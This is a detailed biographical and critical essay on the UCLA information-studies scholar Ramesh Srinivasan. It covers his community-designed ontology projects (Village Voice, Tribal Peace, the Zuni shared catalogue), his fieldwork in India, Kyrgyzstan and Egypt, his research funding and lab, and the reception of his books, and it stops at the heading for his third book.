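# Ramesh Srinivasan: from engineering and the MIT Media Lab to UCLA

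## Studies at Stanford, MIT and Harvard, and the Village Voice project

Ramesh Srinivasan is a professor of Information Studies, the study of how people organise, store, find and use information, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he has taught since 2005. He writes and comments on technology companies, artificial intelligence and democracy. He came to those subjects from engineering, through building information systems together with their users. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman has described him as a designer whose fascination with "digital diversity" drew him into cultural anthropology.

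Srinivasan's first degree, from Stanford University, was in industrial engineering, the design of whole systems of people, machines and materials. According to his CV, he was a research assistant there in 1997 and 1998 to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose best-known argument is that casual acquaintances often pass on news that close friends cannot. In 1998 he also assisted the sociologists Susan Olzak and Michael Hannan with research on organisations and social movements. His CV dates the degree to 1998, but the title page of his MIT thesis gives 1994. The research posts fit 1998 better, and the title page may give the year he enrolled, since a four-year degree that ended in 1998 would have begun in 1994.

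From 2000 to 2002 he was a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Laboratory, where engineers work with designers, film-makers and educators on experimental media. Walter Bender, who supervised his master's thesis, had co-written a paper on Silver Stringers, an online journal published by a group of older people. The other two readers of the thesis were Glorianna Davenport of the laboratory's Interactive Cinema group and David Cavallo of its Future of Learning group. Media Lab Asia, a programme through which the laboratory and the Indian government sought to develop digital tools for poor and rural communities, provided the funding.

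### Who draws the categories

An archive of dozens of short videos about people's lives needs a rule for deciding which videos belong together. The standard rule was to group videos in which the same word occurs. In *Village Voice*, Srinivasan (2002) proposed using an ontology instead. In information systems, an ontology is an explicit map of the categories in a subject and the links between them. A cookery archive, for example, might file "bread" and "cakes" under "baking". Someone who looks up baking will then find a video about a rye loaf even if the cook never says "baking".

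Specialists usually drew such maps. The company Cycorp, for example, was trying to write down common sense for computers in formal logic, in a vast database called Cyc. Srinivasan concluded that a scheme as elaborate as Cyc would be hard to share across a community. He preferred concept maps, diagrams in which learners work out for themselves how the parts of a topic connect, and he proposed that the people in the videos draw the map. He called the result a community-designed ontology and hypothesized that it would spread knowledge through a community better than a keyword index.

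He first tried the idea in Tikavali, a farming village of close to 3,000 people about two hours from Delhi. The Jiva Institute, a non-governmental partner of Media Lab Asia, had long-standing ties there, and for a month in September and October 2001 it trained villagers to make videos. They produced 30 stories, most of them plain first-person accounts. A 17-year-old with a repair shop said that the struggle to earn a living left no room for plans. A woman of about 70 recalled working on other people's land. Srinivasan thought the two could learn from each other in a village divided by caste, class, religion, gender and age. But drawing up an ontology would take patience and repeated visits, so he needed a community closer to home.

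He found one among the Somali refugees of Boston, whose number had grown from about 3,000 to 5,000 in five years. He reached them through the Somali Development Center in the Jamaica Plain district, where he tutored teenagers. The centre's leaders at first doubted that a video website would help people with poor internet connections, or that a neighbourhood that already met in person needed one. They later accepted it as a way to introduce new arrivals to the community and as a source of material for their weekly cable television programme.

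His own filming went badly. People were uneasy about an outsider with a camera, and some of the older women would not let a non-Muslim film them. After two months he looked instead for Somalis who would make the videos themselves. Seven people aged 15 to 20 made 50 stories in a month, about two hours of footage. He also tried to recruit adults, but was still waiting for their videos when he wrote the thesis.

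### The workshop and the website

On 11 April 2002 the centre held two sessions, each with 20 to 30 people, to turn the stories into an ontology. Two of the centre's leaders, Abdi Yussuf and Abdul Hussein, ran the sessions with Srinivasan because about four-fifths of the videos were in Somali and many older participants spoke no English. They played the stories from a VHS tape because the centre's computers could not handle the website. Anyone could stop the tape when they saw something that mattered to the community. The group then argued about it, and if they agreed it belonged on the map, someone drew it on the whiteboard.

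One video showed teenage boys and girls dancing to hip hop at a party. Some participants thought it disrespectful to Islam, and most of the young people disagreed. The group did not settle the argument, but they agreed that religious tradition, sexuality and generational difference were all current issues, and they added the three to the board and linked them. The method is clever because it lets people agree on a category while holding different views. Its weakness is that the consensus partly depended on who felt free to talk. Srinivasan noticed that some teenagers kept quiet while their elders were in the room and told him what they thought afterwards.

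The finished map was a tree of about 25 categories. "Traditional customs", for instance, had dress, music, food and home or family beneath it. Authors who uploaded a video saw the whole tree as a list of tick-boxes and ticked as many as they thought applied. Viewers chose categories from the same tree and then saw a page with a small picture of every video in the archive, with closer matches shown brighter. Clicking a picture made that story the point of comparison, and the others brightened or faded according to what they had in common with it. Srinivasan adapted this display from Michael Murtaugh, an earlier MIT student who had used it for a portrait of a former president of the institute.

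To set each story's brightness, the program listed the categories that its author had ticked, plus every broader category above them in the tree. It counted how many of the viewer's choices were on that list and divided by the highest count that any story reached, which gave a number between 0 and 1. The tree therefore made a difference only when people used its broader categories. A story with only "9/11" ticked would light up for a viewer who chose "cultural adaptation", the heading above it. But if the program followed the outline printed in the thesis, the same story would stay dark for a viewer who chose "nomad vs. urban", which is under the same heading.

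### The test against keywords

For the comparison Srinivasan made a second version of the site with the same display but no tree. The young film-makers tallied the words that people spoke in their videos, leaving out words such as "is" and "and", and he tagged each video with its five commonest. Thirty Somali immigrants from the Boston area tried both versions, in Somali, over one week. They could stay as long as they liked, with a minimum of three minutes. The site logged what they did, after which they scored each version on twelve questions and gave an interview. The logs came out strongly in favour of Village Voice:

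| Average per person (standard deviation in brackets) | Keyword version | Village Voice | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time online, in seconds | 263 (205) | 967 (891) | 4.15 |
| Clips browsed | 2 (0.7) | 7 (2.7) | 9.7 |
| Clips played | 1 (0.4) | 3 (0.8) | 8 |

A t-value compares the difference between two averages with the variation in the data, and for a group of this size, a value much above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the interviews, 25 of the 30 participants preferred Village Voice, two preferred keywords and three were undecided. They explained that keywords could not find a silent video, and that a search for "citizenship" brought up clips in which somebody said the word, but not related clips about refugees or Somali politics.

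Srinivasan acknowledges several limits. Participants played few clips in either version and spent much of their time working out the screens. Many told him they would have explored further if they had been more used to computers. The most common complaint about Village Voice was that its multi-level tree was harder to use than a plain list. Participants also pointed out that few Somali homes had internet access and that important members of the community were missing from the stories. A feature for recording spoken replies to a video was not ready in time for the test.

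He does not discuss some other problems. In interviews, people called the keyword site "the first version" and Village Voice "the second", which suggests that they used them in that order, so some of the extra activity may be due to practice. Long visits are also hard to interpret when visitors are struggling with the screens. The survey statistics contain mistakes too. He calculated them as if there had been 12 respondents, but there were 30 respondents and 12 questions. For question 10 he prints a strong result for Village Voice, although the keyword version had a slightly higher average score. He counts ten of the twelve questions as clear wins for Village Voice, but recalculating from his printed averages with 30 respondents leaves eight. The other four ask about on-screen messages, information and the look of the interface, which the two versions largely shared, so the corrected result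 makes more sense. The most reliable finding is probably that 25 of the 30 people said they preferred Village Voice, although they said so in person to the system's designer.

### Harvard and Tribal Peace

In 2002 Srinivasan moved to Harvard's Graduate School of Design as a doctoral research fellow, advised by Jeffrey Huang and Hashim Sarkis. He helped teach courses on the internet and architecture, digital art and physical computing, and in the winter of 2004–05 he lectured at the University of California, San Diego. The NMartProject's *Ramesh Srinivasan* page lists his other student work, including PhotoGlas, a website that made montages of news photographs, and Public Body, an installation for pedestrians in a Boston tunnel. *Village Voice* (Srinivasan, 2003), a conference paper with the same main title as the thesis, recast the Somali project as a model for museums that want to exhibit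 a community in its own terms. Work in Tikavali was still continuing then.

He received the doctorate in 2005, but its name varies between biographies. It is a "Ph.D. in design studies" in the introduction to an interview published by Jenkins (2017), *Whose Global Village?*, and a "Doctorate in Design and Tech Studies" in Srinivasan's CV. Doctor of Design is the more likely title because Sarkis is among the thesis supervisors in the Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Thesis in Satisfaction of the Degree Doctor of Design*, a listing for doctoral candidates, though only a Harvard record of Srinivasan's degree would settle it.

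The dissertation, "Weaving Spatial, Digital and Ethnographic Processes in Community-Driven Media Design", remained unpublished, but *Ethnomethodological Architectures* (Srinivasan, 2007) presents its main case in a long section taken directly from it. The case is Tribal Peace, a web archive for the Native American reservations of San Diego County, whose peoples (Kumeyaay, Luiseño, Cupeño and Cahuilla) had lost land, languages and contact with one another under the reservation system.

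The archive ran on an existing network. In February 2001 Hewlett-Packard awarded the local tribal chairmen's association $5 million over three years for what it called a Tribal Digital Village. Ross Frank, an ethnic studies scholar, writes in *The Tribal Digital Village* that by March 2004 tribal members had built and were running a wireless network that linked almost 50 tribal buildings and over 900 computers. Frank counts 18 reservations, while Srinivasan counts 19. Frank also reports that few tribal members felt comfortable speaking at the project's open steering meetings, a problem much like the one with the Boston teenagers. The organisers therefore limited the monthly planning meetings to tribal representatives and project staff.

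The tribal leaders invited Srinivasan to design a system for exchange and preservation on top of this network. He spent the first months visiting schools and meetings and getting to know elders, and over half a year he made contact with nearly 100 interested people. A committee of residents took charge, with Shonta Chaloux of the San Pasqual reservation as its public leader, and chose a manzanita tree as the site's emblem. In April 2004, 45 people from 14 reservations met at San Pasqual to watch the videos that residents had made and to draw up categories. Srinivasan attended only as an observer. The participants grouped ocean, desert, and darkness and light under "Image Themes", a heading that might mean little elsewhere but fitted how they thought about history and the cosmos. The committee kept meeting to revise the map of categories, which eventually held 83.

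By the time of the evaluation, 310 people had opened accounts. Srinivasan puts that at about 6 per cent of the reservations' population, but Frank's figure of roughly 7,675 residents would make it nearer 4. From August 2004 onwards, users consulted over 90 per cent of the categories each month, and they showed no lasting preference for material from their own reservation. The most important finding is that total use rose and fell with the time Srinivasan himself spent on the reservations. He reports this link openly, though at a "100%" confidence level, which no statistical test can deliver. The range of stories people watched seemed to depend instead on whether schools were using the archive in lessons. He wrote that "the jury remains out" on whether such systems could last without the researcher, but added that in April 2006 use of this one was still at about its earlier average level.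 Tribal Peace had no comparison version, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the residents' own categories drew more use than ordinary ones would have.

### Fluid ontologies

Srinivasan and his adviser, Huang, named the idea that connects the two archives in *Fluid Ontologies for Digital Museums* (2005). They define fluid ontologies as flexible structures of knowledge that evolve with a community's interests. Museums and libraries were then putting much effort into fixed standards so that institutions could exchange catalogue records. Srinivasan and Huang wanted the categories to emerge from the people using the collection. They list four ideas: the makers of the content help to define the categories; users can share their own arrangements of the material, called "metaviews"; the structure keeps changing; and software agents track what people look at and adjust the structure for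 them.

No single system in the paper does all of this. In Village Voice, the community could redraw its map at a meeting. Eventspace, an archive for design work that began at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, let each user build a personal view of the collection, and students in two Harvard classes made 20 to 25 of these views. Tribal Peace was to have the software agent, which would recommend unfamiliar material to each visitor. Srinivasan and Huang concede that an ontology that changes only when people meet does so in steps and is "not truly fluid", and that the method for creating it is imprecise. They report approximately 100 participants in the Boston test, but their table of results is identical to the one in the thesis. The thesis and the 2003 paper both give 30 participants, which is the more reliable figure.

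The meaning of the term soon narrowed. In the 2007 article, Srinivasan says explicitly that the fluidity he has in mind comes from people who meet, discuss the collection and redraw its categories, not from browsing patterns. He kept this sense in his book *Whose Global Village?* (2017). In *A Clustering-Based Semi Automated Technique to Build Cultural Ontologies* (2009), however, Srinivasan, Pepe and Rodriguez acknowledge that this method is very slow, needs an ethnographer (a researcher who spends long periods among the people concerned) and involves only a small part of the community. Tribal Peace had taken close to two years of fieldwork. As a less demanding substitute, the three tested a procedure in which residents separately judge how similar pairs of topics are, and an algorithm builds the tree from their answers.

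## Research at UCLA and the Digital Cultures Lab

According to Srinivasan's CV, he was an assistant professor of Information Studies at UCLA from 2005 to 2012 and an associate professor until 2018. The CV has no separate entry for his promotion to full professor, so the 2018 date is inferred from the end of his associate professorship. Another line of the CV reads "2005-Present: Professor", and short biographies often use the same shorthand, as the Aspen Ideas Festival did in 2019 when it introduced him as a professor in two departments "since 2005".

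Srinivasan's second department is Design|Media Arts. His CV lists this link as an affiliation, and as only a "courtesy" one for his years as an assistant professor. His current UCLA profile describes it as a "joint appointment", a term that usually means a post shared between two departments. The campus newspaper, the Daily Bruin, corrected its 2015 article *UCLA center hosts event on social impact of digital technology*, which had originally called him an associate professor of Design|Media Arts. As an associate professor, he was also affiliated with American Indian Studies, and in the autumn of 2012 he held visiting posts at Stanford and at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

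He is now also assistant director of DataX, UCLA's data science initiative, responsible for community engagement. His CV, from about 2024, lists him as chair of the Faculty Executive Committee of the School of Education and Information Studies from 2023. The newer profile does not list that post, so his term may have ended.

### Zuni objects in other people's museums

Srinivasan's largest early project at UCLA dealt with Zuni objects that had left the community long ago, unlike Village Voice and Tribal Peace, in which people sorted videos made by members of their own community. Museums in several countries hold objects made by the Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, who had little say in how those museums described them. Srinivasan's partners were Jim Enote, then director of the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center at Zuni, Robin Boast of the Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology in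 Cambridge, England, and Katherine Becvar of UCLA. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds scientific research, paid for the work.

*Digital Museums and Diverse Cultural Knowledges* (Srinivasan, Boast and colleagues, 2009) argues that indigenous people had too little say in how museums catalogued objects. Museums had begun to invite them to help with exhibitions and write labels, but exhibitions close after a few months. Museum staff still controlled the catalogue, which holds the permanent record of each object. They were also standardising its entries, with fixed fields such as "Object Type" and "Date of Creation" and approved lists of words to put in them. The paper grants that standards have benefits, such as sparing users from learning a new system each time, but objects that a standard fixes the assumptions of the people who wrote it, and that the Zuni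 had not been consulted.

The team tested public tags and comments in an experimental catalogue called Blobgects, which they gave to Inuit high-school students in Canada and museum-studies students in the United States. Srinivasan, Boast and colleagues (2009) report in *Blobgects* that these features alone did not get either group talking about the objects. The entries were in specialist language and gave so little context that users did not know where to start. The study was exploratory, and none of the students were recruited as Zuni experts, but it explains why the team did not simply put a comment box under each Zuni pot.

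In *Diverse Knowledges and Contact Zones within the Digital Museum* (2010), Srinivasan, Becvar and colleagues compared what Zuni experts knew about objects in several museums with the museums' records. They found two large gaps. Zuni participants and museums told different stories about the same objects, and the records left out how people used them. In the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center's *Collaborations*, staff of the Zuni museum recall a visit to Cambridge where they judged every description of a Zuni object inadequate and many wrong. Some objects had no description.

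The Hopi, another Pueblo people of the region, have the same problem, and one of their objects shows how much a record can miss when it lists only size, material and condition. Hays-Gilpin, Ito and Breunig (2020), in *Decolonizing Museum Catalogs*, went through the entries for about 200 Hopi wicker plaques at the Museum of Northern Arizona. Only four gave the Hopi word for a plaque. Outsiders call one design a "wedding plaque", but its Hopi name means "holding together plaque". A bride gives such plaques to the groom's family in return for weaving her wedding clothes. When the groom dies, his family buries the plaque with him, and his spirit rides it down to the underworld.

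The 2010 article borrows the term "contact zone" for the kind of museum it advocates, one where people with different kinds of knowledge meet without one side's account replacing the other's. Under Srinivasan's earlier method, the Somali and Native American groups had argued until they agreed on a single map of categories. The Zuni catalogue would instead keep the museum's description and set the Zuni one beside it, even where the two contradicted each other.

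### Building the shared catalogue

The Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, funded the next stage. *IMLS Interim Performance Report Narrative* (Srinivasan, 2010) describes the first months. The partners met at Zuni in December 2009, with one joining by teleconference. Enote told them that people at Zuni feel hopeless when they think about objects kept elsewhere, often without knowing where.

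The plan was to copy the museums' records to a server at Zuni. Religious leaders would first look at each object and decide whether all Zunis, only certain groups, or only the leaders themselves could see it. People would then come to the Zuni museum, browse what was open to them and add text, sound or video, choosing who could see each comment. After the advisers had a chance to review these additions, web hooks, small programs that react when a record changes, would send the additions to the museum that held the object.

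Nobody knew how much work this would make for the advisers. Checking hundreds of comments would be daunting, but one careless comment could make sacred knowledge public. For the time being, the partners settled on two labels, "Public" and "For Zunis Only", and let each contributor choose between them.

By May 2010 a prototype was running at Zuni with 9,582 records from four museums and 1,257 images. Connecting it back to the museums was harder because several of them used ARGUS, a closed commercial cataloguing program that the web hooks could not easily reach. The museums had to export their records as spreadsheets, so later changes would not reach Zuni automatically.

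More museums joined anyway. In April 2011 five Zuni representatives spent a week in New York to add over 1,700 objects to the database, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Zuni Delegation Visits AMNH* (2011). The National Park Service paid for the visit, so this part of the database did not depend on Srinivasan's grants. The database became Amidolanne, the Zuni word for rainbow. The Zuni museum now lists seven partner museums, including ones in Cambridge and Osaka.

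Srinivasan's *Designing Technology to Support Non-Western Community Knowledge* presents Amidolanne as a system that treats each party's voice as "sovereign" and does not filter it through existing standards. This is only half right, because the design includes a good deal of filtering by Zuni advisers, and the community decides what goes back to the museums. For a people whose ceremonies outsiders have filmed and published, that control is probably worth more than an unfiltered exchange.

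Hays-Gilpin and her two co-writers give the best assessment of the project. All three worked at partner museums and had small roles in it, though they had not seen its final reports. They think the idea is strong because curators want correct information and Zunis want to know what museums took away. But in practice, the technology was expensive and error-prone, and understaffed museums could not spare the time to take part properly. Some Zuni participants did not want pictures of their objects outside the community at all, while others hoped that a wider audience would support Zuni claims to land and water.

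The number of objects was also a problem. After looking at photographs of several hundred of the thousands of pots, participants did not want to go on. They cared more about historic photographs and about finding sacred objects they might get back. Several said they needed to handle an object to judge it. Enote said that "visual repatriation may be visual but it isn't repatriation". The curators do not report how many comments Zunis added or how many corrections museums adopted, so it is hard to say how far the catalogue achieved its aim of changing museum records.

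### Cameras in one village, meetings in another

Srinivasan first saw villagers make videos in 2001 in Tikavali, near Delhi. "Re-thinking Digital Cultures and Divides: The Case for Reflective Media" (2012) tested the use of video cameras in a study that followed two villages in the south Indian state of Andhra Pradesh for two years. Ardhavaram, where people could not read or write, received video cameras. Kesavaram, the comparison village, kept to its customary spoken meetings.

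In Srinivasan's work, "reflective media" are media that people use to record their own circumstances, look at them together and decide what to do. The idea draws on the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued that poor people get fewer chances to practise the "capacity to aspire", his term for the skill of picturing a better future and a way to reach it. Srinivasan concluded that filming and watching together gave the people of Ardhavaram that practice. They found it easier than the people of Kesavaram to agree on what mattered and to act on it as a group. He used the result to criticise programmes that hand out technology and expect benefits to follow, as well as participatory schemes that consult villagers without helping them form their own aims.

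For the question of whether cameras cause collective action, the sample is only two villages, one with cameras and one without, however many people live in each. A more energetic headman or an old quarrel between families could produce the same difference. The village with cameras also had visits from a researcher from abroad. At Tribal Peace, use of the archive had risen and fallen with the time Srinivasan spent on the reservations, and something similar may have happened in Ardhavaram. To separate the effect of the cameras from that of the visits, a researcher would need many villages, chosen at random, some of which got visits but no cameras.

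A close study of two places is better at showing how a change comes about than how often it does. If neighbours watch a video about a shared problem, start to argue about it and then take it up with an official, that is evidence that video can work this way. The comparison with Kesavaram also guards against crediting the cameras with a district-wide change, such as one brought by a new government scheme. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that reflective media can help a village organise, but only weak evidence that they usually will.

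### Online politics in Kyrgyzstan and Egypt

Srinivasan was also studying people who used the internet against governments. The Christensen Fund, a private foundation, gave him $50,000 for research in Central Asia in 2007 and 2008. He worked in Kyrgyzstan, where protesters had driven President Askar Akayev from office in 2005. In 2009 he and Adam Fish published "Internet Authorship: Social and Political Implications Within Kyrgyzstan", and they later wrote the book *After the Internet*.

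The fieldwork in Kyrgyzstan included bloggers who had taken part in overthrowing an authoritarian government. Such bloggers are good sources on how activists wrote, whom they reached and what risks they ran, but weaker ones on how much the writing mattered, because a researcher who starts with bloggers will hear little from protesters who never read a blog.

After the uprising that removed Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, Srinivasan did fieldwork in Egypt and published two articles about it in *The Information Society*, in 2013 and 2014. Many foreign commentators had credited Facebook and Twitter with the uprising, but Srinivasan stressed the people who turned up in person, including those from poorer neighbourhoods, and argued that online activism alone could not have kept the protests going.

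He also found that social media gave a distorted picture of events. Users shared the same material among people who already agreed, and some of it was false. Anyone following from a distance could mistake the most repeated version for what was happening in the street. On-the-spot interviews are a sensible way to discover this, since people who were there can point out what the online version got wrong. But interviews cannot show how large the distortion was, which would require systematically comparing posts with an independent record of events.

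The argument fits his later research on radio in Bolivia, published with J. Ramos in 2018 as "Double Codes: Community Radio in Bolivia". Radio is cheap, and listeners do not need to be able to read. Aymara women, trade unions and peoples of the Amazon all used it to organise. People often listened together and heard the same thing at the same time, whereas each user of a social network sees a different selection. Srinivasan also discussed the political complications of stations that depended on the state for money.

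### Who paid for the research

Srinivasan's CV contains three NSF grants, which add up to just under $1 million. These are his own figures for the main outside grants:

| Years | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | NSF (award 0621016) | $300,000 | Probably the Zuni and Cambridge project |
| 2007–2008 | Christensen Fund | $50,000 | Research in Central Asia |
| 2009–2013 | Institute of Museum and Library Services | $352,000 | The shared Zuni catalogue |
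| 2011–2014 | NSF (award 1057137) | $254,000 | Not stated |
| 2015–2016 | Michelson Family Foundation | $25,000 | Probably the Digital Cultures Lab's workshops |
| 2018–2021 | NSF (no award number) | $444,534 | Not stated |

The purpose of the first NSF grant is inferred from its dates, which fit the project, and from the 2009 article on digital museums, which names the NSF as the project's funder. It is also unclear whether he held the largest grant, from 2018, alone. According to a note at the top of the list, he was the sole principal investigator, the person in charge of a grant, except where an asterisk appears. The 2018 grant has an asterisk, but so do several small UCLA research grants and some of his job titles, so the asterisks may only mark recent additions to the CV.

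### The Digital Cultures Lab

Srinivasan told the Daily Bruin that the idea for the lab came from Egypt, where he had been struck by how people used social media to mobilise and expose corruption in 2011. His own research had shown how incomplete the online picture was, so a centre that studied technology together with its users was a logical next step. The newspaper's November 2015 report dates the lab's founding to spring 2015, and his CV also supports 2015, though some sources give autumn 2013.

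The lab held its first public event on 14 November 2015 at Augustus F. Hawkins High School in South Los Angeles. Professors from the University of California's Los Angeles, Santa Barbara, Merced and Davis campuses ran three workshops with the school's teachers. Students did projects on police brutality, Black Lives Matter, local businesses and reclaiming parks. According to UCLA, one group designed a logo against El Salvador's abortion laws, under which 17 women had gone to prison after miscarriages. Others turned their research into graphics or made a three-dimensional "cyber mural". Mark Gomez, who taught history at the school, hoped the day would lead to a lasting relationship with the university.

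Ung-Sang Lee, a doctoral student in education at UCLA, coordinated the lab. Lee researched ways to give under-represented students more say over technology in schools. The staff planned further workshops in other UC cities and an event in April 2016 on how different communities use and regard drones. Srinivasan wanted the programme to expand abroad.

There is little independent documentation of what followed. The Daily Bruin covered a single Saturday, and the university's story was publicity adapted from the school's own magazine. Srinivasan's CV has no list of publications by the lab, and his books and articles are credited to him and his co-writers, so it is difficult to separate the lab's work from his own.

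The lab's finances are just as hard to trace, because the CV doesn't list any grant under the lab's name. The Michelson 20MM Foundation sponsored the first event, so the $25,000 Michelson grant in the table probably belongs to the lab. A $10,000 UCLA grant for "Diversity and Global Cultures", which began in 2014, may also have helped. The first two NSF grants and the museum grant ended before 2015, so they cannot count as the lab's funding, and nothing in the CV connects the 2018 grant to it.

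The lab's name varies between sources. Srinivasan's CV calls it the "UCLA Digital Cultures Lab" and the website of UCLA's Burkle Center calls it the "UC Digital Cultures Lab", while his UCLA profile also lists him as director of a "UC Center For Global Digital Cultures". UCLA's *Department of Education Research Impact* describes the lab as a "UC-wide" centre whose work reaches every continent. Professors from four campuses taught at its first event, and its early description of itself listed members at eight of the other nine UC campuses. But Srinivasan founded the lab and still directs it, its coordinator was a UCLA student, and a UCLA school lists it among its affiliated centres. "UC-wide" fairly describes the people the lab drew on in 2015, but it is more of an ambition for the lab's structure, because there is no sign of a budget or governing body shared between the campuses.

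## Three books and how they were received

Srinivasan drew on this fieldwork in three books. New York University Press published *Whose Global Village?* in February 2017. Polity published *After the Internet*, which he wrote with the anthropologist Adam Fish, later that year, and MIT Press published *Beyond the Valley* in October 2019. The first two are mainly for scholars and students, while the third is for general readers and has much more about the power of large technology companies.

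### Whose Global Village?

Srinivasan opens his book by denying that electronic media have drawn the world together into the "global village" that the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan predicted in the 1960s: "The new technology revolution is neither global nor cross-cultural." He argues that companies and institutions in Europe and North America produce most of the technology, and that everyone else has to use it on the producers' terms.

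In the interview with Jenkins, Srinivasan gives two reasons why internet access does little to reduce inequality. People who already have money and power are better equipped to exploit any new tool, and the tools, from their screens to their algorithms, reflect the outlook of the company that made them. Each new user also gives the company more data to profit from. Srinivasan would start with what a community cares about, and only then decide whether to design something new or adapt something that exists.

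His best example is the rule for who may see what. Western technologists like to say that "information wants to be free", and many of their systems show everything to everyone. Some of the indigenous groups he worked with guard their knowledge to preserve their traditions and, as he told Jenkins, to "spread blessings to the world". For the Zuni, whose religious leaders decide who may see certain objects, an open website could do damage. Jenkins adds that changes that look democratic in the West may break down distinctions of rank that helped these cultures survive.

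That is convincing for sacred knowledge, but it leaves open who speaks for the community. A system that follows the elders' wishes may not suit the young, as Srinivasan had found when Somali teenagers in Boston kept quiet in front of their elders. It is also unclear how far the example extends, since many people outside the West use the same phones and apps as everyone else, and most have no sacred archive to protect.

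Jenkins also asked whether any part of the idea of a connected world could be saved. Srinivasan answered that the "global village" assumes people everywhere want to join a village held together by Western tools. He did not explain how locally designed systems would connect with one another, though the shared Zuni catalogue is probably his best answer to that question.

The most searching review, *Book review* (2017), appeared on Culture Digitally, a blog for media scholars. The reviewer praises the book for starting with particular places, and admits that, if asked to study technology globally, they would have begun with cables, satellites and markets, and so made many of the mistakes that Srinivasan corrects. But they doubt that "ontology" is the right word for his method. Computer scientists usually draw up an ontology in advance, which makes it the kind of rigid scheme that Srinivasan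 wants to avoid. The reviewer also wonders when a fluid ontology would "freeze solid".

The word "ontology" suits Village Voice and Tribal Peace, which used actual maps of categories. The reviewer takes the term in the book to mean something looser, a willingness to keep learning from a community as its members reflect and reach agreement. The word adds little to that idea. A map of categories freezes when people stop meeting to revise it, which could easily happen after a researcher leaves.

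Dan Earle, who works for an Ontario teachers' union, reviewed the book in the union's magazine in 2018 and told education workers not to ignore it. He accepts that the fieldwork showed marginalised groups benefiting from technology they had created themselves. Neither Earle nor the Culture Digitally reviewer asks how many people used these systems or for how long, which is where the evidence is weakest.

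The Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink also interviewed Srinivasan. In *Tech Anthropology Today*, Lovink (2017) considered the book all the more urgent because over half the world's people now live in cities and the rural minority has to adjust to them. Kressbach's (2019) two-page review, *Ramesh Srinivasan. Whose Global Village?*, appeared in the humanities journal *Critical Inquiry*, and Tao Fu and Eric Tsetsi reviewed the book for journals of internet and mobile-media research.

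Some of the warmest praise comes from endorsements rather than independent reviews. Jenkins, who had known Srinivasan as a master's student, endorsed the book as a "powerful corrective" to utopian ideas about the internet. The two "selected reviews" on Srinivasan's own page for the book, from the activist Winona LaDuke and the satirists the Yes Men, are also endorsements.

### After the Internet

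*After the Internet* responds to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Fish told other internet researchers when announcing the book that it was about what comes after "a broken internet". In answer, the book presents cases in which activists, hackers and indigenous communities use pieces of the existing internet for their own purposes.

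Srinivasan and Fish had been working together for nearly a dozen years when they published *After the Internet* (2017), and its acknowledgements show what each contributed. Srinivasan brought his work with the Zuni and the San Diego reservations, and three years of contact with activists in Cairo. Fish, then a lecturer in sociology at Lancaster University in England, brought research on politically motivated hackers, some of it written with Lucas Follis, and fieldwork in Iceland in 2015. In *All posts by Adam Fish*, he describes enrolling in a Manchester workshop on breaking into computer servers "ethically", and in a course for commercial drone pilots, to study the people there.

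The first chapter begins on the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea, which Srinivasan visited in 2009. Crocodile hunters there work at night and find the animals by the shine of their eyes. Torch batteries had become too expensive, so one hunter used the light of a mobile phone and a mirror. Srinivasan and Fish take this as proof that people with few resources can use a device for purposes its makers never imagined. They call such a combination of technology with local beliefs, geography, politics and money an "assemblage". The hunter was ingenious, but he was also acting out of need, on a river where most villages had no electricity.

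The chapter then criticises plans to close the "digital divide", the gap between people with and without internet access. Google's Loon project was meant to provide access from high-altitude balloons, and Facebook wanted to use drones. Srinivasan and Fish object that both companies treated connection as a purely technical problem. A village that wanted a different, less commercial internet would have no way to "protest against an automated system in the sky".

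Later events supported them on this point. Google's parent company closed Loon in 2021 because it could not get the costs low enough, and Kenyans who had been using it since the previous year had no say. Their broader claim, that access on average reinforces inequality, is weaker. They cite research in which richer and better-educated people had faster connections and more skill, and so gained more from being online. But a poor farmer can be better off with a connection even if a rich one gains more from it.

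The chapter on hackers often describes hackers who were themselves exposed. Higinio Ochoa, a member of a group linked to the Anonymous movement, posted a taunting photograph of his girlfriend without removing the location data, which helped the FBI find him. The book calls this "selfie-incrimination". It also reproduces the LinkedIn page of Ross Ulbricht, founder of the online drug market Silk Road, and a document about attacks on computer networks by a unit of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The cases are a useful warning that skill with computers does not keep people hidden, but they cannot show how common such slips are, because the public rarely learns the names of hackers who avoid them.

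Srinivasan drew on his fieldwork in Cairo to write about the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. His examples include both online and in-person activism. In June 2011 activists held a "Tweet-Nadwa", an in-person meeting with a live online conversation. The film collective Mosireen gathered footage of the protests, and Tahrir Cinema showed films in Tahrir Square, where people could watch them without an internet connection. These examples fit his argument that online activism alone could not have sustained the protests. The army also used the square, and one photograph in the book shows a military helicopter dropping flags on the crowd in early July 2013, around the time the generals removed President Mohamed Morsi.

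Fish's Icelandic material is about whether a country can become a "data haven", a place where information is safe from foreign governments. The idea goes back to a July 2008 speech in Iceland by the American activist John Perry Barlow, who hoped the country would become "the Switzerland of bits". Motherboard's *The Pirate Party's 'Poetician' Plans to Make Iceland a Data Haven* reports that the speech was a turning point for the poet Birgitta Jónsdóttir, who was in the audience and later helped found the Icelandic Pirate Party. The country's banks collapsed that autumn. According to an interview Fish published on an anthropology blog, many Icelanders blamed secrecy, which made freedom of information popular. The Pirates won three seats in parliament in 2013.

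Activists proposed copying the best protections from other countries, such as Sweden's law on journalists' sources and New York's on libel. But Silk Road had kept a server in an Icelandic data centre, and the FBI obtained it fairly easily. Fish saw this as a serious weakness in the plan. The case shows that American investigators can still reach data stored in a friendly country, though a government that helps close a drug market might still refuse to hand over a whistleblower's files. The Pirates never governed, and they lost all their seats in 2024.

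The comments that accompany *After the Internet* come from its publisher. The Australian bookshop Abbey's carries three on its page for the book, including one from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who found "a rare balance between alarmism and hope". Appadurai was hardly a detached judge, because the book uses his work on globalisation, and Srinivasan's study of two Indian villages had also drawn on his ideas.

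### Beyond the Valley

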